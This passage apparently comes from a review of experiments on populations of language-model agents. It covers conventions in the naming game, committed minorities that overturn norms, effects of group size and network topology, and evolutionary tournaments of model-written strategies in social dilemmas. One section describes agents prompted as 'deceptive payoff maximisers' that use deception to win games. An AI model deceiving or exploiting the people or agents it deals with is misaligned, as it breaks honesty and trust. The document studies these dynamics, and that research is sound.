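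The tests with committed agents are evidence about barriers, because the population starts at a convention and the experimenter varies how many agents depart from it. For every model, M was at least as hard to overturn as Q. But how reliably populations reached M did not predict how hard it was to overturn. Llama 3 populations always reached M, yet it was overturned when one agent in eight was committed to the alternative. Llama 2 populations reached M slightly less often, but overturning it took committed agents making up two thirds of the population.

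With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 26 of 40 populations reached M, although the two names were equally hard to overturn. The difference may be due to chance, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. Comparisons between models are rough because the Llama 3 tests with committed agents used 48 agents, a shorter memory and only three runs.

A committed minority can also overturn a convention that would survive an ordinary invasion of the same size. The invasion barrier applies only to mutants that can switch back, and committed agents never do. When all the Llama 3.1 agents started with Q, the population moved to M by itself. M would therefore have returned even if every agent had switched to Q at once, so its invasion barrier was effectively 100%. Yet ten committed agents out of 24 could replace M with Q.

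### How unbiased agents produce a biased outcome

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced M's advantage in Llama 3.1 populations to how agents respond to particular histories. After its first interaction, an agent nearly always repeats the name it used if the interaction succeeded and switches to its partner's name if it failed. Up to this point, the agents treat Q and M alike.

The difference appears after two failures. An agent that played Q and then M, and heard the other name each time, chooses M next with probability 55%. An agent with the opposite history, M and then Q, chooses M with probability 85%, compared with the 45% expected if it treated the names alike. Averaged over the two histories, agents choose M 70% of the time. As M becomes more common, agents who use it succeed more often and keep using it. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not have revealed this preference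 for M.

One critique argued that such results cannot be distinguished from data leakage, in which models reproduce what they saw in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to study how populations behave in an established experimental setting, not to test whether conventions emerge under arbitrary conditions. Familiarity with the naming game might help explain why agents reach agreement, but would not obviously explain why they prefer one arbitrary name. Llama 3 populations also showed a bias when the names were random strings.

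### What happens in larger populations

Querying a language model for every choice is too slow for very large populations, so in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded each model's choice probabilities after every possible history of up to five interactions. They then simulated agents that chose according to those probabilities. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 on eleven pairs of words.

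As the population grew, more runs settled on the same word, until all runs that reached agreement did. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", for example, the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100% in successively larger populations. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) finds that this shift from chance to bias also depends on how much agents communicate and how strongly they adapt.

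In a small population, a few lucky matches can push the group into another basin. In a large one, chance averages out, and every run follows nearly the same path into whichever basin contains the empty-memory state. Flint and colleagues derived equations for an infinite population and found that both words are stable in some cases. Agreement on the less favoured word would then last if it were established, but *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that large populations starting from the same conditions never reach it. Honest signaling in the Sir Philip Sidney game had a similar problem.

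Even when every run ends at the same word, that word's basin size may be less than 100%. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have any of 1,365 histories, and a population state is the share of agents with each history. Estimating basin size would require sampling many of these states, and the result would depend heavily on how the researcher weighted them.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same recorded probabilities to repeat the tests with committed agents in populations of 10,000. They call a word "strong" if populations tend to reach it from empty memories and "weak" otherwise. This table gives the median committed share needed when any two agents can meet, leaving out conventions that collapsed without any committed agents:

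| Model | To overturn the strong word | To overturn the weak word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% |

The strong word, the one that populations tend to reach, was harder to overturn in 34 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. It was easier to overturn in six, and the other four were ties. Some of the six reversals may be small, since the method locates each threshold only to within about one percentage point. The word that populations tend to reach is therefore usually the one that resists change better, but the tendency does not indicate how much better. For example, the two thresholds for Phi-4 are almost equal, although large populations reliably reach only one of the words.

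Both results can change when agents interact only with their neighbours. Large populations of GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" over "he" when any two agents could meet. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, 95% of populations of 10,000 agents settled on "he". In networks where a few agents had many connections, the median share of committed agents needed was 3% when they had the most connections, 16% when they were chosen at random, and 35% when they had the fewest. A barrier expressed only as a share of the population doesn't account for how well connected the committed agents are.

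### Agents that can read each other's programs

The naming game has no uncooperative option, so it shows how conventions form but not whether cooperation survives competition. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied competition between agents that submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other player's code and can base its moves on it. The language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for three types of agent:

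- **Payoff maximisers** try only to maximise their score.
- **Cooperative payoff maximisers** also avoid deceiving or exploiting the other player.
- **Deceptive payoff maximisers** use deception wherever it helps.

Each pair of agents played ten stages. In every stage, their programs played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player earns a point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two points when the other player takes a coin of that colour. From the second stage on, each agent could read the other's previous program and rewrite its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoff for each pairing of types into the replicator equation, with each type starting as a third of the population.

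Payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like tit for tat are effective and simple to program, while the Coin Game also requires reasoning about space and time.

The path from equal shares shows only which basin contains that state. In the original stag hunt, a population that starts evenly split always ends up hunting hare, although a quarter of all states lead to Stag. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also published a flow field, a diagram whose arrows give the direction of change for mixtures of the three types. In the Coin Game, all the arrows lead to payoff maximisers, so their basin covers practically every mixed population. In the prisoner's dilemma, the arrows lead to two different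 outcomes, and a single path would show only one of them. Running the equation from many random mixtures would give estimates of basin size.

Those estimates would apply only to these three types and these measured payoffs, which come from ten runs per pairing. Deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents, so small errors in the payoffs could move the boundary between the basins. The all-cooperative population is stable among these three types, but a fourth type of program might still exploit it.

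### Strategies written by different models

Zúñiga Bolívar's comparison of model versions extends a 2025 experiment that Richard Willis and colleagues ran with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It covers four newer models from three developers. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral programs for each of three prompt styles. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds and used the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments. In the population of twelve agents, those that earned more were more likely to spread.

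This table gives the percentage of 500 runs in which aggressive strategies took over with the basic prompt. In the columns with mistakes, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive at start | 4 of 12, with mistakes | 8 of 12 aggressive at start | 8 of 12, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
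| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

If copying ignored payoffs, each type would take over with a probability equal to its starting share, as in the last row. Aggressive strategies took over less often than that in all these conditions, so selection worked against them, but only weakly when players often made mistakes. Without mistakes and from an equal start, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Neutral strategies, which also mostly cooperated with each other, narrowly led in the other two. In the 2025 experiment, aggressive strategies took over in 4% to 19% of runs from the same start.

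The payoffs show that aggression took over by luck in this table's runs without mistakes. With the basic prompt, cooperative agents from all four models earned more than aggressive ones against every type. Against an aggressive agent, for example, an aggressive Claude agent averaged 1.00 a round and a cooperative one averaged 1.89. Under the replicator dynamics, aggression would disappear from any population that contained cooperative agents, so its invasion barrier and basin size are both zero. It still took over in 12% to 36% of runs that started with eight aggressive agents, because chance has a large effect in a population of twelve.

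One prompt style described the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this produced aggressive strategies that did resist cooperation. A lone cooperative agent among aggressive ones lost 0.31 a round, and a lone aggressive agent among cooperative ones lost 0.78. If these were the only types, aggressive agents could drive out cooperators that made up less than 28% of the population. The population with eight aggressive agents starts near that threshold, since a third of its agents are cooperative or neutral. Aggression took over in 65% of runs, almost exactly the rate expected from chance alone.

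### Cooperation in larger groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable result for cooperation in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote programs to play three group games with either a collective or a selfish attitude. The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude chosen by a user who earned more. With groups of 64, the populations moved towards selfish attitudes and low total payoffs.

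One of the games shows why a larger group makes cooperation harder. Each player can keep one unit or put it into a common fund, which doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players. Contributors get back half of their own unit in a group of four, but only about 3% of it in a group of 64. In both groups, everyone would earn twice as much if all contributed as they would if nobody did. Players also see only how many others cooperated, not who did, so they cannot retaliate against a particular defector the way tit for tat does.

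This does not contradict the cross-provider results, where each match had two players who could respond to each other for 1,000 rounds. The studies differ in game, group size and copying rule, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

### Do agents adapt while they play?

Models of learning usually assume that behaviour moves towards higher payoffs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents do this within a game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total less than 120, everyone loses their remaining units with a known probability, called the risk. Contributing nothing is an equilibrium whenever the risk is below 100%. If the risk is at least 50%, each player contributing 20 units in total is also an equilibrium, so the players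 may face a choice between two conventions.

The five models were Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. All except Grok contributed close to 20 units at every risk above zero, including risks so low that a group would do better on average by contributing nothing. Grok usually contributed much more. With no risk, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed between 18 and 37 units, which could only lower its payoff. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff, but their contributions hardly changed.

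The agents responded to their partners, but seldom in the most profitable way. Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five players that followed fixed rules. The models earned the most they could in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of these the best choice was to contribute an equal share. Once the outcome could no longer change, Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing, while Qwen and Grok contributed another 8 to 16 units on average.

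In the naming game, by contrast, agents readily switched to a partner's name after a mismatch. Language-model agents can therefore adapt quickly when they only have to match a partner, but may respond little to payoffs in a harder game. If so, the replicator dynamics are a better model of operators copying successful agents than of an agent's behavior within a single game.

Huynh and colleagues also calculated the long-run effect of such copying. They assumed that agents tend to copy others who earn more and that a new language model enters only rarely. With six agents, who all play in the same group, Qwen had the largest long-run share at every risk level tested, but with 30 agents in randomly formed groups, Gemini had the largest share at risks of 50% and 90%.

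Qwen often contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If the other five players each contribute 20 units, the group misses its target by 2. At a risk of 90%, the player who gave 18 then expects 2.2 units and each of the others expects 2.0, although all would have kept 20 if the group had met the target. In a population of one group, the player who gave 18 has the highest payoff, so others copy it. In a larger population, it can earn less than agents in groups that met the target. But population size also affects which models play together and how a newcomer spreads, so this difference in payoffs may not be the only reason the winner changes.

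### What changes during an experiment

None of these experiments retrained a language model during a run, so they do not test the effects of updates or distillation directly. Copying replaced agents in some of them, but only with duplicates of types already present:

| Experiment | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | Each agent's memory | The model and its instructions |
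| Flint and colleagues; Passaro and colleagues | Each simulated agent's memory | The recorded choice probabilities |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Programs while payoffs are measured, then only the shares of the three types | The model and the three sets of instructions |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Shares of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents | The 75 programs for each model and prompt style |
| Willis and colleagues | Shares of each combination of model and attitude | The programs |
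| Huynh and colleagues | Contributions within a game, then only the shares of the five models | The models and their prompts |

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, did introduce new behaviour. Three agents started with written rules to cooperate, and three with rules to free-ride. Over 30 generations, a language model rewrote each group's rules in turn, and a search kept versions that scored well. The free-riders' score rose from 0.18 to 0.78 and the cooperators' from 0.37 to 0.78, out of a maximum of 0.8. A score of 0.78 required at least 96% of the available contributions, so both groups ended up cooperating almost fully.

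The score directly rewarded contributions to the common fund, so this result does not show that cooperation would survive competition for individual payoffs. When the search instead rewarded free-riders' rules that lowered the cooperators' score, that score averaged only 0.20. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues that also selected among agents' prompts. Selecting them by individual success led to defection, while selecting them by the success of whole groups preserved cooperation.
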